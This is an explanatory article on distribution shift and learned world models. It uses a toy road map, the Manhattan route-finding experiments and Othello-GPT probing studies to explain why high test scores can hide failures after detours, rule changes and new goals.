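# Distribution shift and the reliability of learned world models

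## Training data, test scores and world models

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a neural network to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan, and 99% of the routes it produced for new trips were valid. When they replaced about 1% of its turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible route to the destination, the share of valid routes fell to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

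Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A system's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. A distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the situations the system meets in use. Researchers have found failures under shift in route-finders, game-playing programs, robots and language models, often in systems whose test scores had shown no sign of a problem. A common explanation is that these systems lack an accurate world model, meaning a representation of an environment's possible states and how actions change them.

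### What a held-out test measures

Researchers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and score the finished system on it. This catches memorisation, since a system that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. Vafa and colleagues used a stricter split, in which no pair of origin and destination appeared in both the training and the test data, so the 99% does not come from recalling whole trips.

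The test trips, however, came from the same taxi records as the training trips, and the researchers generated directions for both by computing the shortest path. An in-distribution test uses new cases with the same range and frequencies as the training data. If its *n* cases are independent draws, the score *p* estimates the system's average success over the training distribution, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 99% on 10,000 cases, that is about a tenth of a percentage point. More cases would make the estimate more precise, but only for the same distribution. No shortest path contains a wrong turn and a recovery from it, so testing on more of these routes could not have shown what the network does after a wrong turn.

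Rare situations pose a milder version of the problem. If one training case in a thousand involves a closed street, a system can fail on every closed street and still score 99.9%.

### States, actions and rewards on a small road map

Researchers usually describe an environment by its states, the actions available in them, a transition rule and a reward. A town with six intersections can illustrate all four. The numbers are driving times in minutes, and the car has to reach F.

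```
A --1-- B --1-- C
|       |       |
2       2       1
|       |       |
D --2-- E --2-- F
```

A state describes everything that affects what happens next, which here is the intersection where the car is. The actions are north, south, east and west. The transition rule gives the next state for each state and action. For example, going east from B leads to C. If there is no open street in the chosen direction, the car stays where it is and a minute passes. The reward is −1 for each minute until the car arrives. From A, the total reward is −3 on the fast road through B and C, −5 on the route through B and E, and −6 on the route through D and E.

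In most environments, the same action can have several results, and the agent (the person, robot or program that acts) receives only observations, such as camera images, from which it has to infer the state. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual notation: *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for the next state given the present state and action, *p*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ) for the observation given the state, and *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for the reward given the state and action.

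A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick actions. It is usually a trained network, but for this town a short table is enough: east at A, east at B, south at C. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely. The Manhattan network instead learned to predict the next direction in the routes it was given, without any reward. It still works as a policy because, given any partial trip, it outputs a next turn.

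Suppose a policy learns from recorded trips that all start at A and follow the fast road. The trips determine its choices at A, B and C but don't constrain its choices at D and E. The policy scores 100% on new trips from the same records, but this in-distribution test misses two faults. If the car starts at E, it may drive west, away from its destination. If the street between B and C is closed, the policy will keep choosing east at B and the car won't move.

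### Explicit and implicit world models

A world model of the town would represent the six intersections and where each turn leads. If the street from B to C closed, an agent using the model would only need to remove that connection, search again, and take the five-minute route through E. The policy table has no entry for the connection, so it can't be corrected this way. This is a large part of why researchers expect world models to help under distribution shift.

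*Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by the company World Labs, traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. *World Models* (2026), a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, follows the idea into machine learning through the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who paired a neural controller with a second module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by such a model.

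An explicit world model is a network that is trained to predict the results of actions and that a planner can query. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe two core components in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing such systems. An encoder compresses an observation into a list of numbers that represents the state. A predictor takes that state and an action and returns the next state. The planner is separate software that searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result best meets its objective.

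In the six-intersection town, the encoder would turn a dashboard photograph into "at A". Four actions over three steps give 64 possible sequences. The planner runs each one through the predictor, finds that three end at F, and picks the one that takes three minutes. Real problems have far too many sequences to list, so planners sample some, keep the promising ones and sample again near those, or use the predictor's gradients to improve a sequence step by step. The agent then carries out only the first action or first few actions, observes where it is, and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Alternatively, they can train a policy on experience predicted by the world model, so that the agent doesn't need to search when it acts.

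Maes and colleagues stress that a world model is not itself a policy. When an agent fails, the fault can lie in any of its parts. An encoder trained on daylight photographs might confuse B with E at night. A predictor trained without examples of roadworks will still predict that the car reaches C after turning east from B, so the planner will choose the blocked road even though the planner itself is working correctly. The agent's overall success rate does not show which part failed. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper on testing, says that many studies nonetheless report only how well the model reconstructs recorded data and how often the final agent succeeds. These two measures do not separate the model's contribution from the effects of the planner, the reward and the data.

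An implicit world model has to be inferred from a network's outputs. Nobody built a map into the Manhattan network, or a component for working out where a turn leads, but after each sequence of directions its outputs allow some turns and rule out others. Together, these outputs imply a set of places and connections between them, which a researcher can compare with the real streets. The implied map may be inaccurate or even inconsistent with itself.

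### The dispute over the term

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, report that several subfields are building systems they call world models without agreeing on what the term means. Zidan and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, which comes from reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned transition function and a reward predictor. In the broad sense, it is a general-purpose simulator that supports planning and questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

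Text-to-video generators, which turn a written prompt into a clip, are the most contested case, and Zeng and colleagues exclude them. Their definition requires internal representations built from perception, simulation of the results of actions, and long-term memory, and they argue that text-to-video systems lack the complex perceptual input needed. According to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*, they agree in this with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and disagree with those who had called OpenAI's now-discontinued Sora a "world simulator". Some of the team work on Kling, the video generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou, so rivalry with the makers of such products does not explain the exclusion.

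World Labs, by contrast, counts video generators as world models. It distinguishes three kinds of world model, which are renderers that output images, simulators that output states, and planners that output actions. World Labs builds a renderer itself, but acknowledges in its essay that the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above and fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. The argument for including generators is that a coherent video depends on a coherent world. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* gives the example of a generator that receives a picture of a maze and draws a route through it.

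Much of this disagreement is about whether a world model must represent the effects of actions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, compares several rival definitions and finds that they all include this element. Even *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), which treats video prediction as a form of world modelling, emphasises video models that take candidate actions as input. Some evidence supports the requirement. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) cites tests with embodied agents in which fidelity to actions predicted success far better than pixel-level accuracy did. A planner cannot try turning south instead of east in a system that only returns a finished clip. Zeng and colleagues also exclude code generation and web search because these tasks lack multimodal input and contact with the physical world, which this argument does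 not require. Their standard would seem to exclude a learned model of chess too.

Researchers also disagree about where to look for a world model. Vafa and colleagues judge an implicit world model by a network's outputs, while Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look at the network's internals. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that it would be unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game. Under their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, for instance a linear one, converts its internal activations into a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. They call the model learned only if no equally simple function can extract the same description from the raw input,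 since otherwise the information was already available in the data.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition of a world model, so a network can meet it by representing its current location but not where each turn leads. This limits the definition's use for questions about reliability. A linear function could read the current intersection from the Manhattan network's activations in 91% of cases, but the network's routes still broke down when it faced detours.

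### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do under given conditions, and its reliability is how often it succeeds across the conditions it will meet. Its overall success rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share of cases multiplied by the system's success rate under that condition. In an in-distribution test, these shares match those in the training data, but reliability depends on the shares the system meets in use.

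The fast-road policy succeeds whenever the street from B to C is open and fails whenever it is closed. Its training records contain no closures, so its test score is 100%. The same policy, with the same capability, is 90% reliable in a town where the street closes one day in ten, and 0% reliable during a month of roadworks that close the street.

An average score also does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran language-model agents five times on each task and scored the consistency of the outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, averaged over all tasks. If an agent with an 80% success rate always solves the same four-fifths of the tasks, its consistency is 1. If it instead solves every task in four runs out of five, its consistency is 0.36,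 and a user cannot tell which run to trust. The researchers observe that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant but not in an agent that works alone.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on a set of general research tasks and a simulated airline service desk. Accuracy rose much faster over that period than a combined measure of reliability, which covers consistency, robustness to disturbances, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The study used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single harness (the software that supplies a language model's memory, tools and inputs), so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

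Its results on robustness were uneven. Most models performed well when the researchers injected tool failures or changed the format of the data, but some lost accuracy when the same request was reworded. None of these changes altered the underlying task, including the airline's rules on refunds and bookings.

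## What changes when the environment changes, and what makes a change small

Rewording a passenger's request and rewriting an airline's refund rules are both distribution shifts. Rewording leaves the right answer unchanged, so the system only has to recognise the request, but a change in the rules makes the answer it learned in training wrong. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which part of a probability distribution changes and which stays the same.

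### New inputs, new rules and new goals

Let *p* stand for probabilities in training and *q* for probabilities in use. A system that maps an input *x* to an answer *y* learns from pairs with the distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*). Under covariate shift, *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*) but *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*), so the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

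*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic grows, the controller receives counts that were rare or absent in its training. The fast-road policy in the six-intersection town has the same problem with trips that start at E. Covariate shift does harm through such inputs, and a system that had learned the right answer to every possible input would lose nothing under it.

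Sometimes only the proportions change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists sub-population shift, in which the data come from several groups whose shares change. The month of roadworks in the town is an example, because only the share of days with a closed street rises. Prior probability shift, also called label shift, changes how common each answer is but not what the inputs look like for a given answer (*q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*) and *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*)). In an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. A patient with a cough is then more likely to have the disease than before, and a diagnostic system from before the epidemic will underestimate the risk.

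*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines concept shift as a change in the answers while the inputs keep their distribution, so *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) but *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). For a world model, the input is a state and an action, and the answer is the next state. A rule change therefore means *q*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≠ *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for some state and action. Closing the street from B to C is a rule change because going east from B then leaves the car where it is.

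The same street closure can count as a rule change or as covariate shift, depending on what the state includes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) writes the transition rule as *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*), where *c* is a context such as the strength of gravity or friction. If *c* records whether the street is open, the same rule covers open and closed streets, and the closure only makes one value of *c* more common. An agent that can't observe *c* sees the same action in the same place produce a new result.

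Changing the goal changes the reward but not the transitions. If the car has to reach D instead of F, every street still leads where it did, but following the fast-road policy from A now takes the car in the wrong direction. A planner with an accurate world model needs only the new objective. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that can face several of these changes. A new city changes the states in which trips begin, bad weather changes what the cameras record in a given state, a different road surface changes the transitions, and a new destination changes the reward. Unlike the other changes, a new destination usually has to be indicated to the policy, because a single policy could not otherwise serve several goals.

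### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A situation can be new even though the system has met every part of it. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a state by separate factors, such as the position of a robot and the angle of a block. Each factor value and each action appears in the training data, but only some of their combinations do. The paper studies the shift to the remaining combinations, which is a form of covariate shift because the transition rule stays the same.

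The driver makes a decision at three intersections (A, B and C) on the fast-road trips, which include three of the six combinations of intersection and action (east or south). Going south at B is one of the missing combinations, and it is the first move of the detour when the street from B to C closes.

A new goal often produces this kind of shift, because the recorded agent's goal determined which actions it took in which states. In one base task in *AnyGoal*, an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. When the recorded agent is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. A variant of the task asks the agent to reach a corner without touching the block, so it has to combine familiar positions and movements in ways the recordings rarely show. Current world models often failed on variants like this.

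### Shift that the agent causes

An agent can leave its training distribution even if the environment has not changed, because its actions determine which states it meets next. Let *d*(*s*) be the share of time a policy spends in state *s*. If one policy recorded the training data and another now acts, their *d* differs even though the transition rule and the goal are the same. A single wrong turn at A takes the fast-road car to D, where it has no training trip to follow.

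Planning makes this shift more likely because a planner searches for actions that look better than the recorded ones. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They add that the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most.

Suppose a predictor learns from the fast-road trips, in which the only southward move goes from C to F in one minute. It might generalise that south always leads to F in one minute, which is correct for every recorded move. At A, however, the planner compares the real three-minute route with an imaginary one-minute route, chooses south, and the car arrives at D. If the predictor had instead wrongly treated south from A as a dead end, the planner would have taken the fast road and nobody would have noticed the error.

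This asymmetry exists even when errors in both directions are equally common. If 64 plans are equally good and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors, the plan with the highest estimate is overrated by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. The errors average zero across all 64 plans, so testing the model on randomly chosen plans would not reveal the bias.

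### Four ways to measure a change

The driver chooses between four actions at each of five intersections, which makes 20 pairs of state and action. F is not counted because trips end there. The table compares four possible closures, each of which closes one street and leaves all the others open.

| Closed street | Pairs with a new result | Intersections with a new best action | Shortest time from A | Fast-road policy from A |
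|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 2 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 3 minutes | arrives in 3 minutes |
| D–E | 2 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 3 minutes | arrives in 3 minutes |
| B–C | 2 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 5 minutes | never arrives |
| C–F | 1 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 5 minutes | never arrives |

Closing C–F is the smallest change in the table by the share of transitions altered, but the largest by the number of places where the best action changes, because a driver at B now has to turn south and a driver at C has to go back west. Closing A–D alters twice as many transitions but changes no best action. Closing D–E and closing B–C have the same values in the first two columns of figures, yet only closing B–C stops the fast-road policy. Weighting each transition by its frequency in the training trips distinguishes these two, since closing B–C affects a third of the recorded moves and closing D–E affects none.

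Statisticians more often measure the distance between two distributions. A common choice is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A system's error rate in use is at most its error rate in training conditions plus the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs and answers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks a bound of this general form that also holds when the same input can have several answers.

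If all 20 pairs are equally common, closing B–C moves a tenth of the probability to results that never occurred before, so the distance is 0.1. A predictor that was perfect in the old town then gets exactly 10% of its one-step predictions wrong, as the bound allows. But every trip on the fast road depends on the one move that no longer works, so the fast-road policy fails on 100% of its trips from A. The bound doesn't limit this failure rate because it covers only single predictions over a fixed set of inputs.

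For observations, the distance also depends on the driver's policy. On the fast-road trips, the driver sees A, B and C equally often. After the closure of B–C, a driver on the best detour sees A, B and E, which is a distance of one third. A driver who follows the fast-road policy and is stopped after 30 minutes makes one observation at A and 29 at B, which is a distance of 0.63. Repainting every building could make every photograph unlike those in training and raise the distance to 1, without changing any transition, best action or driving time.

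The same set of observations can be close to the training data when its factors are compared separately, but far from it when they are compared together. For each factor in their tasks, Nam and colleagues estimated how densely the training data cover its range, and required at least 95% of the test cases to have a higher density than the sparsest 1% of training cases. All their variants met this requirement. They then applied a similar density threshold to the factors and actions jointly, to measure how new the combinations were.

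Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, divide measures of task similarity into those that compare the structure of two tasks and those that compare performance on them. Their subject is transfer learning, where an agent reuses what it learned in one task to learn another. The most direct measure is how much the reuse helps, but researchers usually have to run the experiment to find out. Structural measures are available beforehand, but they don't guarantee that the most similar task is similar enough for reuse to help. Visús and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single best measure. A claim that a system failed after a "small" change therefore has little content without a named measure.

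A fourth measure is how difficult the task is for people, which can move in the opposite direction from the other measures. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy highway. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, created a version in which all the cars stand still, so crossing is trivial for a person. But the change is large when measured by the game's transitions, because the cars now fail to advance in almost every state.

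The network's inputs are also new. It receives the last four frames together so that it can detect movement. Any single frame from the altered game might look like ordinary play, but no car moves across the four frames, which never happened in training.

Blüml and colleagues test trained agents on simplified games because a failure there cannot be due to greater difficulty. The agents often did badly, which the researchers take as evidence of flawed reasoning. However, the test leaves open whether an agent relied on the wrong cue or simply had no experience of inputs like these.

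### What the training data cannot settle

No learning method can prevent every failure under shift. If two environments produce exactly the same training data, a learning algorithm returns the same system for both (or, if the algorithm involves chance, the same probability distribution over systems). Where the two environments require different behaviour, that system must be wrong in at least one of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both environments.

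The fast-road trips, for instance, are consistent with both a town that has a street from D to E and a town that doesn't. The best first move from D is east if the street exists, which gives a four-minute trip, and north if it doesn't, which gives a five-minute trip. A policy that always goes east at D never arrives if the street is missing, while one that always goes north arrives in both towns but takes a minute longer than necessary if the street exists. The trips contain no information that favours either policy.

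Prediction has the same limit. Nam and colleagues consider data from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. A predictor that ignores the action and returns whatever followed the expert's choice makes no errors on such data, so nobody could use the data to distinguish it from a correct world model. In the town, this predictor has learned that A is followed by B, B by C, and C by F, so it predicts C even after a turn south at B.

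Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, describes how a model can mistake another agent's behaviour for the cause of an action. A driving model might learn to accelerate because the car in the next lane moves, when the actual reason is that the light has turned green. As long as the neighbouring driver always reacts to the light, the data fit both explanations. To separate them, Ghosh has each agent act at random with probability σ during data collection and otherwise follow the expert policy. In three simulated coordination tasks, errors in the recovered causal structure fell as σ increased. The random actions add cases where the two explanations make different predictions, but on a real road a random action can cause an accident.

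The alternative is to add assumptions. A learner that assumes all streets run both ways can infer from the fast-road trips that going west from B leads to A, even though no trip shows this. The inference fails if the street is one-way. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that environments can be constructed in which generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong knowledge about them. Its formal framework alone therefore almost certainly supports no performance guarantees, although the survey does not prove this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) likewise rules out robustness to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

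The available data may not show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* considers a setting with labelled data from before the shift and unlabelled data from after it. Under the paper's assumptions, these data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift. The two need different corrections, so whoever repairs the system has to use outside knowledge, such as the fact that an epidemic has begun.

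### Announced, discoverable and silent changes

A failure after a change counts against a system only if the system had the information to avoid it. Suppose the car receives a message before it leaves A that the street from B to C has closed. An agent with an accurate map can then plan the detour through E. If the car instead drives to B and tries to go east, either the agent's map is wrong or the agent has not used the message to correct it, and both are faults in the agent.

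This judgement assumes that the message reaches the agent in a usable form. The fast-road policy takes only the current intersection as input, so telling its operator about the closure does not change its behavior, and whoever keeps it running is at fault. Adding an input for closures would not be enough if that input read "open" on every training trip, because the data would contain no evidence of what "closed" means and the identifiability limit would apply again. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work in which Benjamins and colleagues compared agents that observe the context directly with agents that train across many contexts without observing it. Language models can receive a new rule in ordinary words, so researchers can test them with the rule stated or hidden.

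If nobody announces the closure and it isn't visible from the intersection, an agent can still discover it by acting. The car drives to B, tries to go east, loses a minute, and then takes the detour, which makes the trip six minutes long. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible agent in the same environment. Here it is one minute, since an agent that knew of the closure would need five. That minute shouldn't count against the agent, because it had no other way to discover the closure. A minute lost on a second attempt to go east should, because by then the agent had the information to avoid it.

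The agent has to remember its first attempt to avoid making a second. A policy that depends only on the current intersection repeats its mistake indefinitely, but one that takes the whole trip so far as its input can adapt. The survey of zero-shot generalisation explicitly allows such adaptation within a single episode. Memory also helps in the town that may lack a street from D to E. An agent that tries east at D, and goes north if the car doesn't move, loses no time if the street exists and one minute if it doesn't. A policy that always goes east stays stuck at D if the street is missing.

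In the altered version of Freeway, the first four frames already show that the cars are standing still, so the change is visible before the agent makes any mistake. It is less certain whether the cars will stay still, because the training data fit both a game in which stopped cars never move and one in which they start again as soon as the chicken steps in front of them. People assume the cars will stay still because they know about cars from outside the game. An agent that fails here lacks that assumption, but it has not necessarily drawn a wrong conclusion from its own experience. The failure still matters to anyone who relies on the agent, because they will expect it to cope with anything that looks easier.

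A change can also be impossible to discover before the first mistake. Suppose the bridge on the street from B to C has become unsafe, with no warning sign or visible crack. An agent with a perfect model of the old town would drive onto it, so an accident would not be evidence that the agent's model was poor. The designer may still be at fault for ignoring the possibility. The detour through E takes two extra minutes. If a collapse is as bad as a delay of 1,000 minutes, the detour is better whenever the probability of a collapse exceeds 1 in 500.

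Training data can support an estimate of the probability that the bridge collapses during a crossing only while conditions stay the same. After 1,500 independent crossings without a collapse, the usual 95% upper limit on that probability is about 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. The calculation assumes the bridge is still in the condition it was in during those crossings, and a silent change makes that assumption false.

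## Testing whether a sequence model has the right map of its world

Before the Manhattan experiments, researchers had already looked for a world model in the activations of a network that learned a board game.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no board, no rules and no indication of which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games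 of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

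A network might predict legal moves from surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, without keeping track of the discs. Li and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers trained to read a fact from another network's activations. Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer of the random-game network, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% in an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%.

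Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes do work if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Players normally alternate turns, so "mine" means black at one move and white at the next, and no single linear function can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board.

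An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and then let the network continue. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves. Unchanged predictions would have averaged 2.68. On boards that cannot arise in legal play, the corresponding averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game leads to such a board, so the network could not have memorized the right moves for it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this work as compelling evidence that a network can keep track of an external state.

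### Legal moves without any knowledge of the board

The share of legal predictions is much weaker evidence than the altered boards. Vafa and colleagues explain why by modeling the environment as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. An illegal symbol leads to a reject state that the automaton can't leave.

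The network *m* recovers the automaton *W* if, after every sequence that leads to a legal state, it can generate every legal continuation from that state and no illegal one. Formally, *L*ᵐ(*s*) = *L*ᵂ(*q*) for every legal state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to *q*, where *L*ᵂ(*q*) is the set of legal continuations from *q* and *L*ᵐ(*s*) is the set of continuations that *m* can generate after *s*.

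Vafa and colleagues prove that a network meets this definition exactly when it gets the set of legal next symbols right after every legal sequence. But a network that predicts next symbols nearly perfectly may still be far from recovery. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always picks each column with probability 1/7, whatever has happened in the game, has no information about the board. Yet with 1,000 rows, each column can have 1,001 heights, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states, and in all of these the model's move is certain to be legal.

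### Testing longer continuations

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages from the 1950s, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two states in an automaton with no redundant states, at least one continuation is legal from one state and illegal from the other, though it may be long.

Suppose the six-intersection town had two more intersections, one east of C and one east of F, and a move into a missing street counted as illegal. B and C would then allow the same three moves (west, east and south), so no test of single moves could distinguish them. Driving east twice, however, would be legal from B but illegal from C. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the interior. The boundary contains the continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at their last step. With B as the first state, "east"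 is in the interior and "east, east" is on the boundary.

The interior can be very large. For two Connect Four boards in the paper, the shortest sequence on the boundary has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards.

To test a network, the researchers take two sequences *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to states *q*₁ and *q*₂, and compare the true boundary with the one implied by the network's outputs. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂. Boundary precision is the share of the network's own boundary that is really legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂. They use these quantities in two tests:

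- **Sequence distinction** uses two different states, and reports both precision and recall.
- **Sequence compression** uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so a pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both sequences and 0 if it does not.

The model that picks Connect Four columns at random never rejects anything, so it has a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0. A compression score therefore means little without the distinction scores.

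Real networks give every symbol at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a symbol as accepted if its probability exceeds a threshold, usually 1%. They can't list every continuation, so to measure compression they sample 30 complete continuations of the first sequence in a pair and check every symbol in them after the second sequence. The pair fails if any symbol is below the threshold. If the continuations average 50 symbols, each pair involves 1,500 checks, and a network that fails one check in 2,200 would score only about 0.5, assuming failures are independent.

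### Three ways to learn Manhattan

The street map in the experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. Every training sequence lists an origin, a destination, the moves between them and an end marker.

Vafa and colleagues created three kinds of training routes. The first were shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi trips. The second were "noisy" shortest paths, each computed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate varying traffic. The third were random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for up to 100 steps. Each walk's destination is wherever it stops.

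| Training routes | Legal next move | Position read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three trained networks do very well on the measures used for Othello-GPT, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest. The new scores differ between the networks. The random-walk network almost always distinguishes different states, but it passes the compression test for only half of them. When the researchers compared only single next moves, its compression score was 100%, so its errors appear after the first move of a continuation.

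The researchers also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and added a false street to the map only where no real one fitted the route. The resulting maps contain streets labelled northwest that run east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were not just random. But the random pairs differed from the training trips, so this test involved a distribution shift. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% on the usual test trips to between 65% and 80%.

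### What the detours did

Vafa and colleagues ran the detour test on all three networks. At each step, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move at a fixed probability, which they varied from 1% to 75% between runs.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
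| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The numbers are the share of valid trips. In an adversarial version, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal move it ranked lowest. The results were similar, except that the random-walk network fell to 0.51 at the 75% rate.

Every street in these tests stayed open and led to the same place as before, so a detour is a covariate shift and not a rule change. The replacement move became part of the network's input like any other move, so a network that had the right map and kept track of its position would have had all the information it needed to finish the trip.

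Press coverage described the experiment inaccurately. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that the researchers "closed some streets" and quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy to 67%. In the paper, the researchers replaced 1% of moves, not streets, and accuracy fell to 69% with random detours and 66% with adversarial ones. The article also says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but the random-walk network's accuracy hardly fell until the researchers replaced more than half of its moves. A real closure would make a previously legal move illegal, and the experiment did not test how any of the networks would handle that.

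The drop from 99% to 69% understates the effect of a detour on the shortest-path network, because most trips at the 1% rate had no detour. Trips in the training data average about 41 symbols (120 million symbols in 2.9 million trips), including the origin, destination and end marker. If each symbol had a 1% chance of replacement, about 1 − 0.99⁴¹ = 34% of trips had at least one detour. If the other 66% succeeded at the usual 99% rate, they made up nearly all the valid trips, and about nine in ten trips with a detour failed.

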